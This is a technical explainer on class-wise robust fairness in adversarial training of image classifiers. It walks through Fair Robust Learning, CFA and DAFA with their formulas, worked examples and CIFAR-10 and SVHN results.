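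In that example, a difference in spread was enough to shrink the effect of the radius. How much this matters for images is unclear. Lee and colleagues measured the spread of each CIFAR-10 class in the internal features of networks trained with TRADES. They found that a class's robust accuracy correlated with its average distance from the other classes, but not with its spread. This supports the idea that cats are hard to classify because dogs are close by, in which case the equal spreads of Theorem 3 are a tolerable simplification. But Lee and colleagues measured the spreads after adversarial training, which may have changed them.

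The model also omits the loss of clean accuracy seen in real networks. In the model, adversarial training with equal radii does not move the boundary, so clean accuracy stays the same, while unequal radii give the class with the larger radius a lower clean error than ordinary training does. In the CIFAR-10 network of Xu and colleagues, adversarial training with a shared radius raised the clean error of every class, though by only 2.9 points for ships. They explain this by dividing the features into robust and non-robust ones, much as the toy model of Wei and colleagues does. Adversarial training makes the network rely less on the non-robust features, and both classes lose clean accuracy.

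A larger radius for a hard class may therefore move the boundary in the class's favour while also discouraging the network from using features that the class may need more than others do. For birds, cats and deer, the boundary shift had the stronger effect at the radii these groups tried. The loss of features could matter more for a class that depends heavily on non-robust features, or at a radius so large that few features remain useful under attack.

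## How does Fair Robust Learning enlarge the radius of failing classes?

In the deer experiment, the researchers picked the class and its radius by hand. Fair Robust Learning (FRL), which Xu and colleagues built on that experiment, sets both during training. It repeatedly measures each class's errors, compares them with the average, and enlarges the training radius of any class whose predictions change too often under attack.

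### Limits on how far a class may fall behind

FRL looks for the network with the lowest average robust error that also keeps every class within two limits:

$$\min_f\;\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal R_{\text{nat}}^k(f)-\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}(f)\le\tau_1,\quad \mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}^k(f)-\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}(f)\le\tau_2\quad\text{for every class }k$$

Here $\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}$, $\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}$ and $\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}$ are the robust, clean and boundary errors. Symbols with a superscript $k$ refer to one class, and those without it refer to the average. In the main experiments, τ₁ and τ₂ were 5 or 7 percentage points. Robust error is the sum of clean and boundary error, so if a network meets both limits, no class's robust error exceeds the average by more than τ₁ + τ₂.

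Xu and colleagues split the limit on robust error rather than using a single one, because robust error already includes clean error. A penalty on the robust error of cats would therefore also put more weight on clean cat images, by an amount nobody chose.

The class errors of their PGD-trained 18-layer network show which classes would fail. Its average clean error over the ten CIFAR-10 classes was 16.2%, and its average boundary error was 39.1%. If a class's errors may exceed these averages by at most 5 points, cats and birds exceed both limits, dogs exceed only the limit on clean error, and deer exceed only the limit on boundary error. FRL enlarges the radius in response to boundary error, so deer get the largest increase, although cats have the highest robust error. Dogs get no increase despite having the second-highest clean error.

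### One round of the algorithm

1. Start from a network that ordinary adversarial training has already made robust. Set every class budget to the test radius, 8/255.
2. Attack a validation set of 300 images per class at the test radius, and record each class's clean and boundary errors.
3. Raise the penalty on every error that breaks its limit.
4. Enlarge the radius of every class whose boundary error breaks its limit, up to a cap of 16/255.
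5. Train the network further with the new penalties and radii, then return to step 2. Stop when every class meets both limits.

The second step always uses the test radius, even for a class whose training radius has grown, so a stronger training attack doesn't by itself make a class look worse.

The penalties in the third step are Lagrange multipliers, a standard device for turning limits into terms of an objective. Xu and colleagues adapted the scheme from work on fair classification by Agarwal and colleagues. Each class has one multiplier for clean error and one for boundary error, both starting at zero, and the objective becomes

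$$L(f,\phi)=\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}(f)+\sum_k\phi_{\text{nat}}^k\big(\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}^k(f)-\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}(f)-\tau_1\big)+\sum_k\phi_{\text{bdy}}^k\big(\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}^k(f)-\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}(f)-\tau_2\big)$$

Training the network lowers $L$, while updating the multipliers φ raises it. After each validation round, a multiplier grows by the class's excess over its limit times an update rate, which is α₁ for clean error and α₂ for boundary error. It keeps growing as long as the class exceeds the limit.

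A larger multiplier for one class also reduces the weight of the others, because the average appears in every bracket with a minus sign. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the only nonzero clean-error multiplier is 0.05, for cats. The weight on the clean error of cats then rises from 0.1 to 0.145, and the weight on that of every other class falls from 0.1 to 0.095. Error rates have no useful gradient, so training replaces clean error with cross-entropy and boundary error with a penalty on changed predictions, as TRADES does.

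Xu and colleagues call the fourth step Remargin. They added it because a larger radius had helped the deer class, while a heavier penalty had not. The full method, Reweight+Remargin, changes both the multipliers and the radii.

With 300 images per class, an error rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.9 points, more than half of a 5-point limit. The birds in the example exceed the limit on boundary error by only 1 point, so sampling error could determine whether their radius grows in a given round.

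### The average missing from the radius update

The printed rule for the radius is

$$\epsilon_k\leftarrow\epsilon_k\cdot\exp\big(\alpha_2(\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}^k(f)-\tau_2)\big)$$

The limit applies to how far a class's boundary error exceeds the average, and the multiplier updates subtract that average. This rule instead compares the class's whole boundary error with a tolerance of 5 points, which every class in the example exceeds many times over.

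The next table works through a single update from 8/255, using the boundary errors of the 18-layer network, a limit of 5 points and, to make the changes easy to see, an update rate α₂ of 1:

| Class | Boundary error | New radius with the average subtracted | New radius as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 53.9% | 8.8/255 | 13.0/255 |
| Cat | 47.9% | 8.3/255 | 12.3/255 |
| Dog | 39.5% | 7.6/255 | 11.3/255 |
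| Car | 28.2% | 6.8/255 | 10.1/255 |

For deer, the corrected exponent is 0.539 − 0.391 − 0.05 = 0.098, and the printed one is 0.539 − 0.05 = 0.489. The printed rule enlarges the radius even for cars, the class with the lowest boundary error. A smaller update rate would slow the changes but not reverse any of them.

The ratio between the radii of deer and cars is 1.29 under both rules, since subtracting the average divides every radius by the same number, about 1.48. The rules differ in later rounds. Under the corrected rule, the radius of deer stops growing once their boundary error is within 5 points of the average. Under the printed rule, it stops only when that error falls to 5%, and no method in the paper came close to that on CIFAR-10. If the errors in the table did not change, all ten classes would reach the cap of 16/255 after three updates under that rule, and FRL would no longer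 favour any of them through its radii.

The corrected rule is also odd because it shrinks the radius of classes well within the limit. Xu and colleagues describe only enlarging the radius of classes that violate the limit, so an implementation that follows their description would leave dogs and cars at 8/255.

I think the printed rule is a slip. An earlier version of the paper also left the average out of the multiplier updates, and the later version restored it there but not in the radius update. The results also make it unlikely that every class trained at the cap for long. On WRN28, the larger of the two networks tested, the full method's average clean error was 15.4%, only 1.4 points above PGD training's, and doubling the radius for all classes would probably have raised the error more. The paper links to its code on Google Drive, but its text alone does not settle which rule the experiments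 used.

### Results under PGD at 8/255

Xu and colleagues compared the full method against PGD training and TRADES on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits. The table shows TRADES with β = 6, the stronger of the two penalties they tried, and the WRN28 results for FRL use limits of 5 points.

| Robust error, average / worst class | PGD training | TRADES | FRL |
|---|---|---|---|
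| CIFAR-10, 18-layer network | 56.4% / 82.7% | 49.3% / 77.6% | 52.7% / 69.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN28 | 52.2% / 78.8% | 47.3% / 71.8% | 53.2% / 67.1% |
| SVHN, WRN28 | 46.7% / 71.2% | 42.7% / 70.6% | 46.8% / 63.1% |

In all three comparisons, FRL had the lowest worst-class error, 4.7 to 8.1 points below TRADES, while TRADES had the lowest average error, 3.4 to 5.9 points below FRL. Compared with PGD training, FRL reduced worst-class error by 8 to 13 points, and its average error was lower on the 18-layer network and slightly higher on WRN28.

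None of these networks met its limits on the test images. Limits of 5 points allow a class's robust error to be at most 10 points above the average, and limits of 7 points allow 14. The worst class of the 18-layer network had a robust error 16.8 points above the average. On WRN28 with 5-point limits, the highest clean error on CIFAR-10 was 9.6 points above the average and the highest boundary error was 8.9 points above. On SVHN, clean error stayed within its limit, but the highest boundary error was 13.7 points above the average. FRL still narrowed the gaps considerably. If the validation images gave similar figures, the algorithm as printed would have kept running.

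Loosening the limits to 7 points made little difference to WRN28. The worst-class robust error rose to 68.2% on CIFAR-10 and 65.4% on SVHN.

The earlier version of the paper also tests FRL on German traffic signs, which is closer to the practical concern that attackers choose their target. Xu and colleagues kept 17 of the 43 sign classes, because some of the others had only about 200 training images, and attacked a four-layer network at 12/255. The worst-class robust error was 49.5% with PGD training and 38.2% with FRL. Average robust error also fell, from 20.6% to 17.5%. They link this drop to the remaining imbalance between common and rare signs, so the improvement may not carry over to balanced data.

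### Does FRL only reduce overfitting?

Wei and colleagues' main objection to FRL is that larger radii for hard classes reduce robust overfitting without raising peak robustness. They also object that it lowers overall robustness, which they consider unfair to the other classes. Their other two objections are that FRL needs a fully trained robust network before its own training starts and that it doesn't account for how much the worst class's robust accuracy changes from one epoch to the next.

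Xu and colleagues report one figure per method rather than separate figures for the peak and end of training, so their results cannot refute the main objection. They trained their baseline for 200 epochs and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, the same schedule that Wei and colleagues used for the same architecture. The baseline's average robust accuracy was 43.6% under PGD. Under the stricter AutoAttack, the PGD-trained network of Wei and colleagues scored 46.7% at its best checkpoint and 43.0% at its last. The baseline of Xu and colleagues was therefore probably past its peak, and part of FRL's advantage over it may come from less overfitting.

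But overfitting does not explain the WRN28 results on CIFAR-10 well, because there FRL moved protection from some classes to others. If FRL only protected hard classes from a late decline, the other classes' robust errors would stay about the same and the average would fall. Instead, the average robust error rose by 1 point while the worst-class error fell by 11.7. The class that was worst under PGD training must have improved by at least that much, so the robust errors of the other nine classes rose by at least 2.4 points on average.

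The boundary-shift argument predicts such a transfer. Its model describes the best possible classifier for given radii and does not include overfitting, so it predicts an advantage for the favoured class at the best checkpoint as well as at the last. The sweep behind the objection raised all ten radii together, which leaves the boundary in place in the model. It would therefore show no gain at the best checkpoint even if enlarging only the failing classes' radii produced one. In the objectors' own test of FRL, most of its worst-class advantage over TRADES was already present at the best checkpoint.

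FRL's multipliers can also move the boundary, so neither the WRN28 results nor that test shows how much of the transfer comes from the radii. Hardy (2022) got a less favourable result in a small-scale reproduction, *[Re] An Implementation of Fair Robust Learning*, where larger radii narrowed the gaps between classes but did not make the worst classes more robust.

The boundary-shift argument supports Wei and colleagues on overall robustness. In the model with equally hard classes, the neighbour loses more than the favoured class gains, so some loss of average robustness is inherent to the method. They measured a loss of 2.4 points of average robust accuracy relative to TRADES at the best checkpoint, and 3.6 points when both methods used weight averaging. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the network's users care more about the worst class or the average.

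A drawback of Fair Robust Learning is that it requires extra training rounds on a network that is already robust. Anyone without such a network has to complete a full adversarial training run first. The validation attack in each extra round covers 3,000 images, compared with the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set.

The repeated runs also support the objection about fluctuations. Over five runs of FRL, the worst-class robust accuracy at the best checkpoint had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 for TRADES. Weight averaging reduced FRL's standard deviation to 0.4 without lowering its worst-class accuracy, so this weakness is easy to fix.

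## How does class-wise calibration shrink the radius of hard classes?

CFA trains a single network from scratch for 200 epochs and resets the radius of every class after each epoch. It responds to a class's errors with a weaker training attack, whereas Fair Robust Learning uses a stronger one. Wei and colleagues combine a rule for the class radius, a rule for the regularization strength, and a form of weight averaging that leaves out networks whose worst class is very weak. They justify the weaker attack by citing the sweeps with shared settings, in which strong attacks and heavy penalties did little for birds, cats and deer.

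### The radius rule

Adversarial training attacks every training image anyway, so it costs almost nothing to record how often the network classifies the attacked images of each class correctly. If $t_k$ is this share for class $k$ in the last epoch, the radius for the next epoch is

$$\epsilon_k\leftarrow(\lambda_1+t_k)\cdot\epsilon$$

Here ε is the usual radius, 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and λ₁ is a constant that Wei and colleagues call the base perturbation budget and set to 0.5 for PGD training. A class with 25% robust accuracy in training then gets a radius of 6/255, and a class with 70% gets 9.6/255.

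A class trains below the usual radius whenever $t_k$ is less than $1-\lambda_1$, which is 50% here. This comparison doesn't involve the other classes, whereas the limits in Fair Robust Learning depend on how far a class falls behind the average. In the PGD run that Wei and colleagues plot, birds, cats, deer and dogs trained below 8/255 and the easy classes trained above it. The formula implies that the network was misclassifying more than half of the attacked training images in each of those four classes, even though the attack on them was weaker than usual.

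λ₁ keeps the radius from becoming too small and also sets the general level of the radii. Without it, a class with 25% training robust accuracy would train at 2/255, and no class could exceed 8/255. With λ₁ = 0.5, every radius stays between 4/255 and 12/255. For TRADES, which has higher training robust accuracy, Wei and colleagues lowered λ₁ to 0.3. The radii can then range from 2.4/255 to 10.4/255, and a class needs a training robust accuracy of 70% to reach the usual 8/255.

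*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes the radii as depending on validation accuracy, but the CFA algorithm uses training accuracy and needs validation images only for weight averaging. The distinction matters during robust overfitting, when rising training accuracy can make the rule enlarge the radius of a class that is becoming less robust on new images.

### Where the feedback settles

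Wei and colleagues argue that the radius corrects itself. If it is too small for a class, the network resists the weak attack easily, $t_k$ rises, and the rule enlarges the radius. If it is too large, $t_k$ falls and the rule shrinks the radius. This works because $t_k$ is measured under the training attack, which uses the class's current radius. Fair Robust Learning always measures errors at the test radius, so its measurements don't provide this correction.

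As a hypothetical example, suppose a hard class has a training robust accuracy of 25% at a radius of 8/255 and gains 5 points for each 1/255 the radius shrinks. The first update sets the radius to 6/255. The weaker attack raises accuracy to 35%, so the next update sets the radius to 6.8/255, and the one after that to 6.5/255. It settles at about 6.6/255. An easy class that starts at 70% and loses 3 points for each 1/255 the radius grows first gets a radius of 9.6/255, then settles at about 9.3/255. The feedback therefore narrows the gap between the two radii from 3.6/255 after the first update to 2.7/255 once they settle.

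These updates settle as long as accuracy changes by less than 12.5 points per 1/255. That seems a safe assumption, because the boundary error of cats in the network of Xu and colleagues averages about 6 points per 1/255. In a real run, the network also changes between epochs, so the values toward which the radii settle change too.

Wei and colleagues say that the radius converges to a "proper range", but the formula gives no reason to think that this range is the best one for the class. The radius settles at the value the formula gives for the accuracy that radius produces. The rule doesn't test whether a slightly larger or smaller radius would make the class more robust at 8/255. The formula doesn't follow from the toy model behind CFA either. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* similarly criticizes most methods of this kind, saying that they choose their class weights by heuristics or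 intuition.

In the same example, changing λ₁ moves both radii but hardly affects the difference between them:

| λ₁ | Hard class | Easy class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.4/255 | 8.0/255 | 2.6/255 |
| 0.5 | 6.6/255 | 9.3/255 | 2.7/255 |
| 0.7 | 7.7/255 | 10.6/255 | 2.9/255 |

Wei and colleagues tried five values of λ₁ in this range, adding only the radius rule to PGD training. All five networks had better average and worst-class robust accuracy than the baseline, and 0.5 worked best. They take this as a sign that the rule adapts well. Another possible reason is that the difference between the radii stayed about the same. In Lee and colleagues' two-class model, only that difference determines the boundary, but the model also predicts that a difference in this direction would hurt the hard class.

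### Why the average radius moves

The rule sets each radius separately and never rescales them to a common average. With equally common classes, the mean radius is

$$\bar\epsilon=(\lambda_1+\bar t)\cdot\epsilon,$$

where $\bar t$ is the average training robust accuracy. For λ₁ = 0.5, the mean is 7.2/255 when $\bar t$ is 40% and 9.6/255 when it is 70%. It equals the usual 8/255 only when $\bar t$ happens to be 50%. As the network learns to resist the training attack, the attack on the average class therefore becomes stronger.

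A similar drift appeared earlier in a method that Wei and colleagues name as an inspiration. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) gave each image its own radius and found that the average rose to about 11/255, compared with the usual 8/255.

CFA's average radius changes during training, so a comparison with a network trained at 8/255 reflects both the differences in radius between classes and the change in overall attack strength. Some of CFA's advantage late in training could come from a higher average radius, as in the sweep with shared radii. Rescaling the radii to a mean of 8/255 after every epoch would separate the two effects.

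### The regularization rule

When CFA is combined with TRADES, the regularization strength follows the same pattern as the radius:

$$\beta_k\leftarrow(\lambda_2+t_k)\cdot\beta$$

Wei and colleagues start from β = 6 and set λ₂ to 0.5. The printed algorithm has ε in place of β on the right-hand side, which must be a misprint. If the formula used ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, a class at 25% would get a regularization strength of 0.02. The network would then train almost entirely on unaltered images and could not have reached the robust accuracies in the paper.

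They also divide the loss for each image by $1+\beta_k$. An image $x$ of class $k$ contributes

$$\frac{\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),k\big)+\beta_k\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_k}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)}{1+\beta_k}$$

The division makes the weights on the two terms add up to 1 for every class. Without it, they would add up to 5.5 for a class with $\beta_k$ = 4.5 and 8.2 for a class with $\beta_k$ = 7.2, so the easier class would count for more overall.

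The next table works through both rules with λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.5, a usual radius of 8/255 and β = 6:

| Training robust accuracy | Radius | β of the class | Weight on clean loss | Weight on penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6/255 | 4.5 | 18% | 82% |
| 50% | 8/255 | 6.0 | 14% | 86% |
| 70% | 9.6/255 | 7.2 | 12% | 88% |

In the general objective with separate loss weights, CFA makes the clean-loss weight $w_k$ 49% higher for the class at 25% than for the class at 70%, but the penalty coefficient only 7% lower. So although the rule adjusts the regularization strength, it mainly puts more weight on clean images of hard classes. The smaller radius of these classes reduces their penalty further.

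The division also makes the whole loss about seven times smaller than the standard TRADES loss. At the same learning rate, the loss has less influence on each training step than the baseline's loss, unless the baseline uses the same division.

With the settings Wei and colleagues used for TRADES, λ₁ = 0.3 and λ₂ = 0.5, the radii are smaller than in the table. The class at 25% trains at 4.4/255 and the class at 70% at 8/255. A class can also count as hard under one rule but not the other. A class at 60% gets a radius of 7.2/255, below the usual value, but a regularization strength of 6.6, above the usual value. The simulated attacker can change this class's images less, but the penalty for the disturbance the attacker causes is larger.

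### Averaging without the unfair networks

CFA adds a condition to weight averaging to keep networks with a very weak worst class out of the average. From epoch 50 onwards, the update after each epoch is

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow0.85\,\bar\theta+0.15\,\theta\quad\text{only if the worst class reaches 20\% robust accuracy on validation images.}$$

If the network fails the test, the average does not change. In either case, training continues from the latest parameters θ, and $t_k$ also comes from the latest network, so the averaging never affects the radii. The final model is the average, $\bar\theta$. Each network's contribution shrinks as new ones are added, and the last twelve networks to pass the test account for about 86% of the average.

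Wei and colleagues set aside 2% of the training images in each class for this test, or 100 per class on CIFAR-10. With so few images, a network whose true robust accuracy on cats is 24% would fall below the 20% pass mark by chance about one time in seven. Such mistakes probably do little harm, since leaving out one acceptable network barely changes the average.

The threshold can also work as a kind of early stopping. If robust overfitting pushes the worst class below 20% for the rest of training, the weight average freezes and preserves an earlier network. For PGD training with CFA, average clean accuracy rose from 80.8% at the best checkpoint to 83.6% at the last, so the weight average must have kept changing after the best checkpoint in at least one run.

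In CFA's printed algorithm, the warm-up phase delays only the averaging. The class radii change as soon as the first epoch ends, although Lee and colleagues describe CFA as starting after the warm-up.

### Results under AutoAttack at 8/255

Wei and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 five times with each method. For every method, they chose as the best checkpoint the one with the highest sum of average and worst-class robust accuracy. This rule favours methods whose worst-class accuracy fluctuates, because it can pick a lucky epoch, so it should help the baselines without weight averaging more than CFA.

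| Best checkpoint, average / worst class | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.3% / 63.9% | 46.7% / 20.1% |
| PGD training with CFA | 80.8% / 64.6% | 50.1% / 24.4% |
| TRADES | 82.3% / 67.8% | 48.3% / 21.7% |
| TRADES with CFA | 80.4% / 66.2% | 50.1% / 26.5% |
| FRL with weight averaging | 83.6% / 69.5% | 46.1% / 25.6% |

With PGD training, CFA raised worst-class robust accuracy by 4.3 points and average robust accuracy by 3.4 points. With TRADES, the gains were 4.8 and 1.8 points. CFA's worst-class figures had standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 points over the five runs, so the worst-class gains are unlikely to be due to chance. However, these results are for the full method, and ordinary weight averaging alone brought TRADES to 49.7% average and 24.2% worst-class robust accuracy.

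CFA lowered average clean accuracy by 1.5 to 1.9 points. With TRADES, the worst class also lost 1.6 points of clean accuracy, although the regularization rule puts more weight on clean images of hard classes. Weight averaging seems to have caused that loss, since TRADES with ordinary weight averaging had a worst-class clean accuracy of 65.0%, compared with 66.2% for CFA. For PGD training, the figures were 61.6% and 64.6%.

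CFA also improved FAT, a method that adapts the attack to each image, from 45.7% to 49.6% on average and from 17.2% to 20.9% on the worst class. Here Wei and colleagues raised λ₁ to 0.7 to keep the attack on hard classes from becoming too weak.

At the best checkpoint, TRADES with CFA was 4.0 points ahead of FRL with weight averaging on average robust accuracy, but only 0.9 points ahead on the worst class. At the last checkpoint, its average was still 4.4 points higher, at 49.3%, but its worst-class accuracy had fallen to 21.5%, below FRL's 24.5%. Someone who cares only about the worst class would therefore choose CFA when using early stopping and FRL otherwise.

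The late decline is consistent with CFA giving hard classes smaller radii and easy classes larger ones. From the best checkpoint to the last, TRADES with ordinary weight averaging lost 1.4 points on average and 3.5 on the worst class, while TRADES with CFA lost 0.8 and 5.0. PGD training lost 5.3 and 3.2 points with ordinary averaging, and 2.4 and 3.9 with CFA. In both cases, the average declined less with CFA and the worst class declined more, as one would expect if larger radii reduce late overfitting at this test radius and smaller ones don't. CFA also averages weights differently, so the radii may not be the whole cause.

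Lee and colleagues reran CFA with its original code and confirmed the improvement on CIFAR-10. Under the A³ attack, the CFA network had an average robust accuracy of 50.8%, compared with 49.8% for their own TRADES network, and a worst-class robust accuracy of 27.6%, compared with 21.3%. The two networks had different training schedules, so some of the difference may not come from CFA.

The results on other datasets are less encouraging. Wei and colleagues also tested CFA on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and claim better overall robustness and fairness across their benchmarks. But Lee and colleagues found no improvement in the worst class on STL-10, which has ten classes and only 5,000 labeled training images. That class's robust accuracy was 7.7% with and without CFA. On CIFAR-100, CFA lowered average robust accuracy from 25.6% to 23.5%, while worst-class accuracy went from 1.3% to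 1.7%. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) measured similar results for CFA on CIFAR-100, with 24.6% on average and 2.0% for the worst class. Each CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, so these worst-class figures amount to one or two images and can't show whether CFA helped.

The lower average on CIFAR-100 could come from the radius rule. With λ₁ = 0.3, the mean radius reaches 8/255 only if the network correctly classifies 70% of the attacked training images. On a harder dataset, the mean radius may stay well below 8/255 for most of training, and nearly every class would then train with a weaker attack than the one used in testing. A larger λ₁ would offset this, though Lee and colleagues did try several settings on the datasets other than CIFAR-10.

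## How does distance-aware training move budget between similar classes?

Fair Robust Learning and CFA set a class's radius from its error rates, whereas DAFA takes into account which classes the network mistakes it for. If the network mistakes cats mainly for dogs, DAFA enlarges the radius of cats and takes most of the increase from dogs, even though dogs are also a hard class. Zhao and colleagues describe this as encouraging a trade-off in robustness between similar classes.

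According to the boundary-shift argument, one reason to move budget between two similar classes is that enlarging their radii equally would not move the boundary between them.

### Cats among animals and cats among vehicles

Some earlier methods for robust fairness borrowed from research on unbalanced datasets, where a network tends to predict the most common classes. The usual remedy is to hold back the common classes in favour of the rare ones, and these methods likewise hold back the easy classes in favour of the hard ones. But Lee and colleagues argue that the two problems have different causes. Under attack, a network trained with TRADES mostly mistakes cats for dogs and other animals, rather than for easy classes such as cars.

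Two networks were trained on five CIFAR-10 classes each, one on cats, horses, deer, dogs and birds, and the other on cats, planes, ships, trucks and cars. The cat images were the same in both. Under the A³ attack, cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes when the other four were animals and the highest when they were vehicles.

Whether cats are a hard class depends on which other classes the network has to distinguish them from. The vehicle classes may have made cats look easier by comparison, since cars and trucks also resemble each other. Cats came last among the animals, even though the distance between cats and dogs is the same in both directions, so something besides that distance must make cats harder than dogs.

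Lee and colleagues also varied the distance more gradually by training networks to tell birds from deer, horses or trucks, listed here from nearest to birds to furthest. They chose these three classes because networks separate them from one another with nearly identical accuracy, which suggests that they are about equally hard. In both normal and adversarial training, the further the other class was from birds, the more accurately the networks classified birds and the smaller the accuracy gap between the two classes.

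The correlation between distance and robust accuracy across all ten CIFAR-10 classes is weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues measured the distance between classes' average outputs at the network's second-to-last layer. But a network that can't tell two classes apart will usually also give them similar internal features, so a small distance could be a result of the difficulty rather than its cause. The experiments with five and two classes avoid this problem because they change a class's neighbours while keeping its images the same.

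### Two theorems on distance

The mathematical model behind DAFA is a version of the two-class model with unequal spreads that lets the distance between the classes vary. The hard class has mean $\eta$ in every feature and standard deviation $\sigma > 1$. The easy class has mean $-\alpha\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\alpha \geq 1$. Increasing $\alpha$ moves the easy class further from the hard class without changing either class's spread.

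The error of the hard class falls as α grows (Theorem 1), and so does the difference between the two classes' errors (Theorem 2). Both results hold for the clean error of an ordinary classifier and for the robust error of a classifier trained adversarially with one shared radius.

The two settings share a proof because an attack moves the two centres closer together, as in the boundary-shift argument. Half the distance between the centres, measured in a single feature, is

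$$g=\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\eta$$

and an attack of radius ε reduces it to $g-\epsilon$. Adversarial training on distant classes is therefore the same problem as ordinary training on closer ones.

For a numerical example, take a single feature, a hard class with mean +2 and standard deviation 2, and an easy class with standard deviation 1. The easy class's mean is −2 in the first column and −4 in the second. The robust errors use a radius of 0.5 in both training and testing:

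| | Centres 4 apart | Centres 6 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Hard class, clean error | 12.1% | 3.0% |
| Easy class, clean error | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Hard class, robust error | 21.5% | 6.3% |
| Easy class, robust error | 7.8% | 2.7% |

The attack widens the gap from about 7 points to about 14 when the classes are close, but only from about 2 to about 4 when they are further apart. Lee and colleagues prove this pattern as a corollary for centres that are far enough apart relative to the spread. It fits their view that the extra unfairness from adversarial training comes from similar classes.

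The theorems concern the difference between the errors, though, and much of that difference disappears simply because both errors get smaller. The hard class still has more than twice the error of the easy class in every pair of rows in the table. The theorems also require the hard class to be more spread out. If the spreads were equal, the two classes would have equal errors at any distance, so distance alone can create a gap only among three or more classes, where a class may have close neighbours on several sides.

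### Why move the nearer boundary?

Lee and colleagues illustrate where a shift helps most with three classes on a line, all with the same spread. The hardest class is in the middle, closer to one neighbour than the other. Suppose the middle class is cats at 0, with dogs at 3 and trucks at −5, all with a standard deviation of 1. If each boundary lies midway between two centres, the errors are 7.3% for cats, 6.7% for dogs and 0.6% for trucks.

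There are two ways to reduce the cats' error by half a point:

| Boundary that moves | Distance it moves | Cost to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Between cats and dogs | 0.04 | 0.5 points for dogs |
| Between cats and trucks | 0.53 | 1.8 points for trucks |

Many cats lie just beyond the boundary with dogs, so a small shift in that boundary recovers enough of them. Hardly any cats lie beyond the boundary with trucks, so that boundary has to move far into the truck region to recover the same number.

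In this example, the shift that loses less average accuracy leaves cats with an error of 6.8% and dogs with 7.2%, so dogs become the new worst class. A close neighbour of a hard class is often hard as well, and it can't lose much accuracy before it also needs improvement. Lee and colleagues accept that the worst class may change, and argue for the nearer boundary because it reduces average accuracy less.

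### Computing the weights pair by pair

DAFA measures how similar classes are from the network's predictions on attacked training images. Let $p_i(j)$ be the average probability that the network gives to class $j$ for attacked images of class $i$. A high $p_{\text{cat}}(\text{dog})$ means that cats are similar to dogs by this measure, and $p_{\text{cat}}(\text{cat})$ measures how easy cats are to classify under attack. DAFA uses $p_{\text{cat}}(\text{cat})$ as the class's accuracy, although it averages probabilities instead of counting correct predictions.

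Every class starts with a weight of 1. DAFA then goes through all pairs of classes and moves some weight from the easier class of the pair to the harder one. If $h$ is the harder class and $e$ the easier one, so that $p_h(h)<p_e(e)$, the amount is

$$\lambda\cdot p_h(e)\cdot p_e(e)$$

The constant λ sets the scale of the transfers. The factor $p_h(e)$ makes the transfer large when the network often mistakes the harder class for the easier one. The factor $p_e(e)$ makes the transfer larger for easier source classes. Lee and colleagues added it after observing that, among neighbours at a similar distance from a hard class, taking more weight from the easier ones gave better results.

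Adding up the transfers gives the weight of class $i$:

$$W_i=1+\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}\Big[\mathbf 1\{p_i(i)<p_j(j)\}\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j)-\mathbf 1\{p_i(i)>p_j(j)\}\,p_j(i)\,p_i(i)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The first term is the total budget class $i$ receives from easier classes, and the second is the total it gives to harder ones.

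Suppose there are only three classes, λ is 1 and the usual radius is 8/255. The middle columns of the table hold the average predicted probabilities:

| Images of | Cat | Dog | Truck | Weight | Training radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.36 | 10.9/255 |
| Dogs | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 6.1/255 |
| Trucks | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 7.0/255 |

Cats are the hardest class, so they receive a weight of 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275 from dogs and 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085 from trucks. Dogs receive 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425 from trucks, which are easier. The weight of dogs is therefore 1 − 0.275 + 0.0425, or about 0.77.

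Dogs end up with the smallest radius, although they are the second-hardest class. A rule based only on each class's accuracy would put their radius between those of cats and trucks. CFA uses such a rule, but it gives harder classes smaller radii, while DAFA tends to give them larger ones. With CFA's TRADES setting of λ₁ = 0.3, and the same probabilities used as the class accuracies, it would train cats at 5.6/255, dogs at 6.8/255 and trucks at 9.2/255.

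The factor $p_e(e)$ reduces how much budget a neighbouring class gives up when that class is itself hard. Without it, dogs would have given up 0.50 instead of 0.275, and their radius would have shrunk to 4.4/255.

### What the weights do in training

Each transfer adds to one class what it takes from another, so the weights always sum to the number of classes. When the classes are equally common, the average training radius stays at ε, here 8/255, rather than drifting as it does in CFA.

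The hardest class can gain at most λ times the probability of a wrong answer, so with λ = 1 no radius can reach twice the usual value. An easy class can lose more than that, because many harder classes can take budget from it at once. Lee and colleagues calculate that, without the factor $p_e(e)$, the weight of the easiest of ten classes could in theory fall to about −8. They therefore raise any weight below a small positive minimum to that minimum, which would push the sum of the weights above the number of classes. Their weights were around 1 in practice, so this safeguard probably mattered little.

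The loss for an image $x$ of class $k$ is then

$$W_k\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),k\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le W_k\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

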